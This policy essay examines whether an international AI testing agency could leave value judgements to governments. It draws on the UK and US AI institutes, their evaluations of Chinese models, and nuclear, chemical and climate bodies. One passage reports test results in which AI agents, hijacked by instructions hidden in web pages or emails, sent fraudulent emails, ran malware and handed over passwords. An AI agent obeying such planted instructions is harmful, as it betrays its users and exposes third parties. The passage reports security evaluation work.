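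People who agree that a pandemic would be terrible can still disagree about whether to plan for the student or the well-funded team, whether to compare a model with the tools of 2021 or those of last month, and how much medical research to give up. The trial by Hong and colleagues dealt with a danger that people widely recognize, but its results could still be used to support opposite rules.

An agency would also do much of its work on borderline cases. As models improve, testers will probably put the chance of serious uplift at 3 per cent, then at 8, well before anyone is sure. An agency that acted only when all its members agreed would have to wait for the most tolerant of them. In the example, it would not act until the chance of a catastrophe reached 20 per cent, 20 times the risk the most cautious member would accept.

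## How have existing AI testing bodies fared under political pressure?

Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test AI models in November 2023, and politicians have since renamed both and changed what the institutes look for. Two international bodies review AI research, but neither tests or inspects anything. Most of the evidence is therefore about technical staff who work for one government. It applies less well to an international agency, because no government could rewrite such an agency's remit alone, although a large one could threaten its budget, as the United States did at the IAEA.

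### Britain drops bias

The British AI Safety Institute's founding document gave it a wide remit, ranging from bias and misinformation to the chance that people lose control of AI altogether. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

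In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute's new name fitted its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also gave an economic reason in a statement that UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces, arguing that Britain could not build a large AI industry unless it dealt with the risks. In the press release on the new name, the government also announced an agreement on using AI for growth with Anthropic, a company whose models its own institute tests.

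Kyle's list seems to separate harm by criminals or hostile states from harm by employers, banks and public offices that use AI lawfully. Seriousness alone doesn't explain the list, because one fraud with a cloned voice is not obviously worse than hiring software rejecting one qualified applicant, and either can happen thousands of times. The division is workable because Britain has an equality regulator for biased employers. But it is based on how the British state is organised and could not have come from testing models.

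The timing of the name change made people suspect other motives, because three days earlier Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* noted the refusal and signs that the government was losing interest in AI safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised a turn towards defence, pointing to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. AI Now argued that companies' most advanced models are themselves a security risk when armed forces rely on them, because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

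Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and on at least one sensitive subject he was right. In December 2025 its researchers co-wrote a large study in *Science* on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. They tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The institute would probably not have published this if ministers had scared it away from political subjects. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

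### The American institute gets a new job

The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, and kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also asked it to assess rival countries' AI and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The second of these new tasks makes it an advocate for the firms whose models it tests.

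Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw the institute's renaming as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of its "core mission under a new name", which he credited to support from both parties. Both views have some support. The laboratory tests for weapons survived under an administration that had cancelled many of its predecessor's AI policies, but the same small staff now also had to work on international competition.

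President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The plan cited free speech, a reason with some merit, since somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation and a federal laboratory is an odd choice. But the same plan directed NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, which requires similar judgments about what is misleading. The administration kept political speech in AI testing but narrowed the subject to a rival's speech.

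Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a government memo on tests of how closely Chinese models followed Beijing's positions. According to the memo, the State and Commerce Departments were asking the models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks.

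### DeepSeek under test

The Center published its first big evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. Its subject was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had alarmed American investors that January. The staff ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

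| Subject | Result | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying harmful requests after a common trick | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for the American models | Security |
| Agents that follow an attacker's instructions | 12 times as likely with DeepSeek's most secure model | Security |
| Inaccurate or misleading party narratives | Four times as many from DeepSeek | Political |
| Software and cyber tasks | Best American model solved over 20% more | Capability |
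| Cost of similar performance | 35% less with one American model | Commercial |
| Downloads of DeepSeek models since January 2025 | Up nearly 1,000% | Commercial |

The security results matter to users in any country, as much to a hospital in Brazil as to the Pentagon. An AI agent reads web pages and emails while it works, and an attacker can hide an instruction in one of them. In the Center's simulations, agents that followed these instructions sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and handed over passwords.

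But these tests measure how easily an outsider can misuse a model, and they would not reveal whether its maker had planted anything in it. Eric Hartford, an American developer who makes versions of open models without their usual refusals, complained that the Center had turned weak defences into a security scare without evidence of spyware or a back door. His complaint about the tone is fair, but it is weaker on substance, because weak defences can let outsiders steal a bank's passwords even if the model's developer meant no harm.

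*NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, published by Daily Security Review, reports that the political test had 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Some questions of this kind have answers that historians can check, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. Others, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, require taking a political position, and governments have worded theirs carefully for fifty years. Counting "inaccurate" and "misleading" answers in one score mixes these two kinds of questions.

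Because the questions are about China, the score can show that a model repeats Beijing's line, but not whether an American model repeats Washington's. China has its own test. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers there to keep at least 2,000 test questions and ensure that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers are acceptable. Its list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values". The same answer about Taiwan could therefore pass in Beijing and count against the model in Washington, even if both laboratories scored it correctly.

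Lutnick went well beyond the results. In NIST's announcement he said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The staff had tested only three DeepSeek models from abroad, so their results didn't cover French or Korean AI, and an American model that attackers can easily hijack is just as unsafe as a foreign one. Still, supporters read the results much as he did. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one who said the evaluation confirmed "what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

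### Less convenient numbers

The Center's later evaluations mostly don't repeat the commerce secretary's message, as they should have if its staff had been fitting their results to it. In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The staff judged that it still lagged behind the leading American models, but in their own results it scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests, by 93.1 per cent to 91.8. They called it "highly censored" in Chinese, where it agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points, and relatively uncensored in English, where it agreed with 7 per cent. They also warned readers not to compare these figures with the earlier ones for DeepSeek, because they had since expanded the set of questions.

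In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that reversed the earlier finding on cost. The new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. The results covered capability and cost but did not include a score for party narratives.

The Center found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Both may have reported their scores accurately, since they chose different tests. The Center's choice is more believable because its staff committed to their tests before seeing the results and included two with unpublished questions, which developers could not train on. They also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they were running the model properly.

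Even so, "eight months" is an average across fields that differ a great deal:

| Field | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (one test) | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Abstract reasoning (one test) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Software engineering (average of two) | 79.5% | 59% | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences (average of two) | 87.5% | 82% | 5.5 |
| Mathematics (average of three) | 98.3% | 96.3% | 2 |

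The Center gave the five fields equal weight and put every model on one scale, where each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. Equal weights are a natural default, but they also reflect an opinion about what matters. A government that cared only about science and mathematics would see two nearly equal models, while one that feared cyberattacks would see a wide gap.

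In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber, a sensible priority for safety because Moonshot was days away from letting anyone download the model. But most of the excitement was about Kimi K3's general ability. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it had just beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web pages. Governments could not learn from the joint assessment how far China had caught up overall. Still, staff from two governments had to agree on a result, which is about as close as official model testing has come to being international, although the two are close allies.

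### Who gets to read the results

The American Center's independence has become more doubtful since the spring of 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported in July. By autumn the Center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The head of NIST is also its acting director.

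*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a newspaper report in June that the administration had told the Center to stop publishing on what leading models can do. The Center still released two assessments of Chinese models the following month, one of Kimi K3 and one of the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). Officials may have exempted Chinese models, or the instruction may have taken effect slowly, and the timing fits either explanation. By November the Center had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

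The most worrying report is an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It cites two anonymous former officials who said that the administration had asked the Center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the Center more money and attention, which it needs. The story contains no example of an altered finding. But the IAEA's Statute forbids staff to take outside instructions, and reporting informally to the White House would be hard to reconcile with such a rule.

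In June the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the Center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the Center harder to abolish or rename, but it would not by itself stop a president from choosing its director.

The rules for testing, like the results, are hard for outsiders to see. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing new models in August but had not released it a month later. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information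 on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test for weapons knowledge can serve as a guide to that knowledge. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials hold a favoured company to the same standard as its competitors.

Meanwhile Scale AI, a private partner of the Center, published some of their joint work. In October it released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports a Scale executive as saying that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject and should make the policy decisions. Relying on a contractor brings a different conflict of interest, because Meta, which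 builds its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025.

### The reports that recommend nothing

Two international bodies have tried to avoid political pressure by not giving advice. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads about a hundred experts who summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI's capabilities, its risks and how well safeguards work. More than 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD have named members of its advisory panel. The report does not recommend policies, and it notes where experts disagree.

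The International AI Safety Report still involves choices about what to cover. The January 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the dominance of a few companies. The February 2026 edition dropped all five as separate topics and concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The report explains its narrower scope partly as a way to complement the new UN panel, and there is no sign that a government demanded the change. But the remaining topics closely resemble those on the British institute's list, and the institute provides the report's secretariat. The United States, which had taken part in the first edition, did not back the second.

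The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 without a vote. More than 2,600 people applied for 40 places, and Guterres chose a list for the Assembly to approve. No more than two members may come from any country, and members serve for three years in a personal capacity. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The delegate was objecting to the UN having this role, not to the scientists, two of whom are American academics. The panel had not yet published anything, so it could not have avoided the objection by being more careful.

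The Assembly's resolution requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and restricts them to non-military uses of AI. In the preliminary report it brought to Geneva in July 2026, the panel could therefore describe the state of the evidence, but it had no mandate to assess autonomous weapons or tell governments which models to restrict. The ban on military subjects probably made the panel easier to accept for countries with large military AI programmes. The same ban would cripple an AI inspectorate, because it could not investigate whether anyone was turning civilian systems into weapons.

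The calm around these two reports is only modest evidence that non-prescriptive science can stay neutral. No company has to delay a product and no country faces sanctions because of what Bengio's team writes. Governments would have much more reason to pressure the writers if a finding had either effect.

### Did anyone change the numbers?

Nobody has shown that a politician altered a test score at either institute, and the Center has published several results that undercut its own government's argument. But politicians plainly did change what was measured. British ministers dropped bias as a topic and added crime. The American plan directed NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework and the Center to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The Center counted a competitor's downloads only because of the plan.

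The test for party narratives is the hardest to classify. The staff had to decide which claims were misleading before they could count any, so the score depends on a political choice. In the hijacking tests, by contrast, anyone can see whether the agent sent the fraudulent email.

Selective publication can mislead as badly as a false score. Suppose a laboratory tests ten Chinese and ten American models, three of each fail, and officials release only the Chinese results. Every published number would be correct, but readers wouldn't learn that the American models failed just as often. The Center has published evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, all Chinese models, and used American models in them mainly for comparison. It has a practical excuse, since it gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements that companies might abandon if it published their models' failures.

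Outsiders can also check some results much more easily than others. Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the public tests, but not with an unreleased American model or with tests whose questions the Center keeps private to stop developers from training on them. If the White House ever softened a finding about an American company, it would probably be one that nobody outside the government and the company could reproduce.

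## Can governments settle the values and leave the agency only the measuring?

The White House could change what its testing centre looked for because no law specified what the centre had to test. A treaty could specify this for an international agency. Governments would agree in advance which harms count, how much help to an attacker is too much, and how much evidence is enough. The agency's staff would run the tests and publish the results, and governments would decide how to respond.

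Suppose a treaty requires restrictions on any AI model with at least a 10 per cent chance of making novices twice as likely, or more, to succeed at a typical laboratory task in making a virus, compared with the ordinary internet. On rough figures from the trial by Hong and colleagues, that chance was about 13 per cent for the models of mid-2025. The agency's staff would report 13 per cent, and the models would be restricted under a rule that governments wrote. Anyone who thought the rule too strict would have to take it up with the governments.

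This answers much of the complaint that experts make political choices. The staff would still choose the tasks and the statistics, but they would no longer decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Governments would accept that judgement when they join, and some answer to voters for it. A government that dislikes the 10 per cent rule can still believe the 13 per cent figure. The arrangement also follows Jeffrey and Betz in leaving the decision to whoever has to act.

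Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, favours an agency of roughly this kind. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he writes that it would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for being "solely focused on ascertaining the facts". He thinks countries already agree on enough to write minimum standards, since hardly anyone wants AI to make biological weapons easy. But bombs were falling on Iran as he wrote. Nobody seriously doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country, yet agreement on those facts had not settled what governments should do. Brundage also expects a "last mile" problem, because inspectors can count centrifuges far more easily than they can learn whether a government has decided to build a bomb.

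### Explosions and earthquakes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) comes closest to pure measurement. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. To detect them, the organization has built 307 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories, which pick up tremors, sound waves in the sea and air, and traces of radioactivity. It sends the data to member states. According to CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016), deciding whether an event was a nuclear explosion "lies with the Member States".

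The staff keep to this even when the answer is obvious. After North Korea's test of September 2017, CTBTO (2017) described the event as "consistent with a man-made explosion" and added that it could count as nuclear only once a station detected radioactivity. Detection had taken about 55 days after the 2013 test. Governments didn't wait for it in 2017. North Korea had announced the test itself, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions eight days later. The staff's caution did very little harm because governments already had the data and were free to draw their own conclusions.

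However, the measuring itself involves a judgement about which errors are worse. The stations record many earthquakes, and the staff screen out those that are clearly natural. *mb Variations* (2021) explains that they start from the hypothesis that an event is an explosion and try to reject it. Doubtful cases therefore stay on the list, which makes sense if missing a nuclear test is worse than having an analyst spend time on an earthquake. One screening rule compares the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface, because earthquakes usually produce stronger surface waves than explosions do. Nobody fully understood why this rule worked, and *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) notes that North Korea's first three tests had stronger surface waves than other explosions of similar size, which made them look more like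 earthquakes.

The treaty deals with this rather well. Its protocol requires the data centre to show numerically how far each event meets the screening criteria, and any government can ask the centre to apply that government's own criteria. A government that is especially afraid of missing a test can have the centre screen out fewer events for it, without imposing that choice on everyone else.

A dispute in 2026 was harder to handle. On 6 February an American official accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, using a technique that muffles the tremor. CTBTO (2026) responded the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. It added that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China's ambassador in Vienna took the statement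 as full proof that the accusation was baseless. The statement did not prove this, because a smaller explosion could have escaped detection.

Eleven days later another American official disclosed a tremor of magnitude 2.75 near China's test site. The same day, CTBTO announced that its stations had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that this data alone could not establish their cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation did not mention them earlier. He cites an estimate by NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, that an explosion would have had a yield of only 3 to 15 tonnes. NORSAR could not rule out small earthquakes.

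Every word of both February statements can be defended, but the first left out something that the second included, and the omission helped China for eleven days. Staff who leave every judgement to governments still decide what to mention. A standing rule to publish every recorded event near a test site, however small, would have removed that choice.

The treaty provides a better way to settle such cases, on-site inspections, but none can take place until the treaty enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. Even then, 30 of the 51 governments on an executive council would have to vote for each inspection.

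An AI agency could copy the open data and numerical reporting used to monitor the nuclear test ban, but it could not have such a simple rule. The ban covers every nuclear explosion, so there is no permitted level to revise. Tests of AI also soon become obsolete as models improve, while a seismometer still works when bomb designs improve.

### A list of chemicals and a ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a list with a broad standard. The list names chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check. The ban covers any toxic chemical, even if it is not on the list, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. For example, chlorine is not on the list because waterworks need it, but a cylinder of chlorine dropped on a town is a chemical weapon.

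In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok family. Novichoks were not on the list, but the broad ban already made using one illegal. The updated list took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, describes how Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an addition in October 2018 and Russia followed with five of its own. Members agreed on the changes in November 2019.

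The narrow technical job of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, did not protect its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. Members unanimously reappointed him in 2000. Two years later the United States, which paid about 22 per cent of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his removal. Members dismissed him in April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani believed the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention. That would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war.

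Bustani challenged his dismissal before the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. According to the judgment, as reproduced by the Brazilian legal site Migalhas, he argued that the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", was vague and that the members had given in to political pressure. The tribunal set the dismissal aside in July 2003. *Casenote*, a legal commentary, treats this as a possible new direction in the law, because a court had overruled an organisation's full membership on removing its chief officer. But Bustani already had a successor, and he received damages instead of his job.

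Nobody had accused him of falsifying a test. If his account is right, the problem was an accurate inspection of Iraq. A treaty that limits the staff to facts would not have helped him, because governments often know in advance which facts they don't want established.

### Who used the gas?

For years the OPCW's investigators in Syria reported whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint team with the UN did name culprits, and it held Syrian government forces responsible for four attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in late 2017. In June 2018, on a British proposal, the OPCW's members voted to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, more than the two-thirds majority it needed, since the 26 abstentions did not count.

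The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) kept the new task of identifying perpetrators as close to measurement as possible. Staff identify them by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons". Staff send their reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, who decide what to do with them.

Opponents did not accept that this was only fact-finding. Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, gave Russia's view that the decision would politicise and divide the organisation. Russia also argued that assigning blame belongs to the Security Council, where it has a veto. Iran argued that the convention gives the staff no right to assign blame. Iran's argument has some merit, because the majority extended the staff's powers by a vote instead of amending the treaty, and 24 governments became subject to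 a power they had opposed. But who dropped a gas cylinder from a helicopter is a question of fact, even if the answer embarrasses someone. The investigators' main value judgement was to choose "reasonable grounds" as their standard of proof, which is lower than a criminal court would require.

The losing side then contested the budget. McLeish reports that in October 2018 a budget that included the new work got 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the 28 it needed from the council's 41 members, with 5 against and 8 abstentions. The full membership passed it the next month by 99 to 27, with 18 abstentions, and voted down a Russian and Chinese proposal to send the plans to a working group. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) describes how a review conference that same month ended without an agreed document because of disputes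 over Syria and attribution. The Dutch authorities had also expelled Russian military intelligence officers after catching them preparing to hack the organisation's networks.

In its first report, in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. A year later members suspended Syria's voting rights. Meanwhile, two former inspectors complained that managers had left out doubts about whether a 2018 attack in the town of Douma had involved chlorine. An internal inquiry concluded that the two inspectors had not seen the later evidence. After Syria's government fell in December 2024, its successors promised to destroy what remained of the chemical programme. Their promise bears out the staff's long-standing suspicion that Syria had never declared everything, though it can't confirm the staff's account of each attack.

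Naming culprits hurt the OPCW badly, but its findings have held up fairly well. Declining to name anyone would also have done harm, because it would have protected whoever used the gas.

### Scientists write, governments approve

Scientists write the long reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments then meet to approve the short summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

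The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change follows almost exactly the proposed division of labour, leaving goals to governments. The panel acknowledged in its 2001 synthesis report that deciding how much climate change is dangerous is a value judgement. Governments made that judgement in Paris in 2015, when they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. They also asked the panel what 1.5°C would involve.

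Line-by-line approval changes the summaries less than its critics suggest. In 2016 Katharine Mach and three colleagues compared drafts with approved versions and found that summaries generally grew, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent reports. In the one summary they followed from start to finish, most revisions came before the approval meeting, when authors responded to written comments, and made the text clearer and more rigorous. At the meeting, governments pushed more for policy relevance and extra examples. But politically sensitive passages shrank when governments could not agree on them.

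Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, helped write one of those passages, on international cooperation, for a report that governments approved in Berlin in April 2014. He complained afterwards that governments accepted it only after authors deleted almost 75 per cent of the text, sometimes because one or two countries objected to a sentence. Governments also removed graphs that sorted countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. Some authors protested. Others pointed out that sorting countries by income also has political implications, because it moves attention from countries that polluted in the past to those that are growing now. The graphs and the deleted text stayed in the full report.

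On this evidence, governments mostly affect what a summary emphasises and omits, and do not change the underlying findings. In return, they are supposed to accept the result as their own, but they don't always. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report they had requested on 1.5°C of warming. That December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

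An AI agency could use this procedure for a yearly review of the science, but it would be a bad way to report on a single model. Drafting and comments take months, and the approval meeting takes about another week. Requiring consensus would also let the government whose company built the model strike out the most important sentence.

### When the number gets old

Governments can leave the measuring to experts as long as what they agreed to measure stays the same, but in AI it does not. Suppose a treaty restricts any model that scores 60 per cent or more on a particular test of hacking. Model A scores 58 and model B scores 62, so only B is restricted. A year later the questions have leaked, and the experts write a new test on which A scores 31 and B scores 29. No threshold on the new test can restrict B without also restricting A. The experts have to decide which test better represents the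 danger governments had in mind, a question governments may never have discussed.

A limit on computing power avoids leaked questions, although it is a weak guide to what a model can do. It still ages. The three main ways to write an AI threshold into a treaty divide the work of keeping it up to date differently:

| Design | Who makes the value judgement | How fast it adapts | How someone could capture it |
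|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit | Governments, once | Years, by amending the treaty | Block amendments, or build just below the limit |
| A limit that experts revise and states can overrule | Governments set the aim, experts propose the number | Days to months | Veto revisions, or control who gets appointed |
| A broad standard that the agency interprets | Mostly the agency | As fast as staff can decide | Influence the staff |

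A fixed limit on computing power gives governments the most control on the day they sign it, because the same amount of computing produces more capable AI every year. The 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974, did not go out of date in this way, because a kiloton is always the same size of explosion.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that looks like an example of the fixed design. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations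 to train when the treaty is signed would take 10²² a little over four years later. Sixteen leading chips of 2025 could then train it in about a week, and the draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. If governments took 27 months to change a threshold, as they did for the chemical list, the computing power needed would fall about twelvefold in that time.

For this reason the draft also restricts research into better algorithms and lets a technical body change its numbers. The Director-General can tighten a limit at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The best-known draft with numbers in its text is therefore a version of the revisable design.

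### Who can say no?

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, even the first limit on training depends on the experts' judgment. They write that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high would do massive harm, so they chose a low one. In doing so, they judged that a limit set too high would be a worse error than one set too low. Governments could endorse that judgment by signing, but the question would come up again each time the limit was revised.

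The vetoes are meant to protect the limits from pressure to relax them, because any change needs both countries' agreement. They do so only partly, because algorithms keep improving and a fixed limit therefore allows more capable models over time. A government that wants such models only has to veto every attempt to lower the limit.

Export controls have already run into this problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinates controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, and it decides by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that Russia has been accused of unilaterally blocking updates to the control lists.

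Governments can reduce the problem by adopting rules that let limits change even when some of them disagree. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise limits on computing power. It cites the EU, where the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without a new law. The European Parliament or the member states acting together can object within a few months, but one government cannot stop the change alone. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer goes further. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, if majorities of both richer and poorer countries agree. The original 1987 treaty required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, and within three years members had agreed to phase them out.

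The United States and China would probably not join an AI treaty that let other countries outvote them. They might accept a rule that an expert revision stands unless both of them reject it. The World Trade Organization adopted a similar rule for its rulings, which took effect unless every member agreed to reject them. The United States could no longer block a ruling it disliked, so it blocked the appointment of new appeal judges instead, and the appeals body stopped working in December 2019.

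Appointments would be a weak point in the draft AI treaty as well. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her. Because the council decides by consensus, neither the United States nor China could force out a Director-General, as happened to Bustani, without the other's agreement. But either could block a second term, so a Director-General in the third year of the first term might avoid displeasing either government.

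Governments could also narrow the experts' discretion with a formula. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power than before. If the requirement for some score fell from 10²⁴ operations to 4 × 10²³, the limit could fall by the same 60 per cent without anyone having to judge how much risk is acceptable. Experts would still have to choose the tests, which the proposal does not specify, and efficiency can improve faster on one test than on another. The proposal also recommends a substantial safety margin, and setting its size requires another judgement about errors. Still, a dispute over which tests to include is smaller and easier to inspect than one over how much danger the world should accept.

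### Leaving it to the agency's judgement

A broad standard would ban, for example, any AI that poses a grave threat to international security, and let the agency decide what qualifies. This kind of standard adapts fastest and can cover dangers that nobody listed, but it hands almost all of the value judgement back to the agency's staff.

Scher and colleagues apply this design to research. Their draft restricts work that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and allows work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. A research division with a representative from every member interprets this boundary and can change it, subject to the same vetoes. Many cases would be easy, but suppose a hospital's engineers find a way to train a scan-reading model with half the computing power, and the method also works for general models. The division would have to weigh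 earlier diagnoses against a faster route to a system that its founders think could kill everyone, and governments would not have specified how much weight to give each.

Few people understand the research well enough to make such rulings. The draft puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies at about 5,000, so many of the agency's interpreters would probably come from those companies or hope to work for them later. Companies could influence the standard just by employing most of the people who can judge what "materially" means.

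The chemical weapons ban is also a broad standard, and it has been workable partly because the quantity of a chemical helps show what it is for. A waterworks, for example, needs a predictable amount of chlorine. A general AI model has no comparable quantity to check, and the same file can help both a vaccine designer and a poisoner. For training runs, the draft avoids the question of purpose by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then don't have to judge intent, but the rule depends entirely on where the limits are set.

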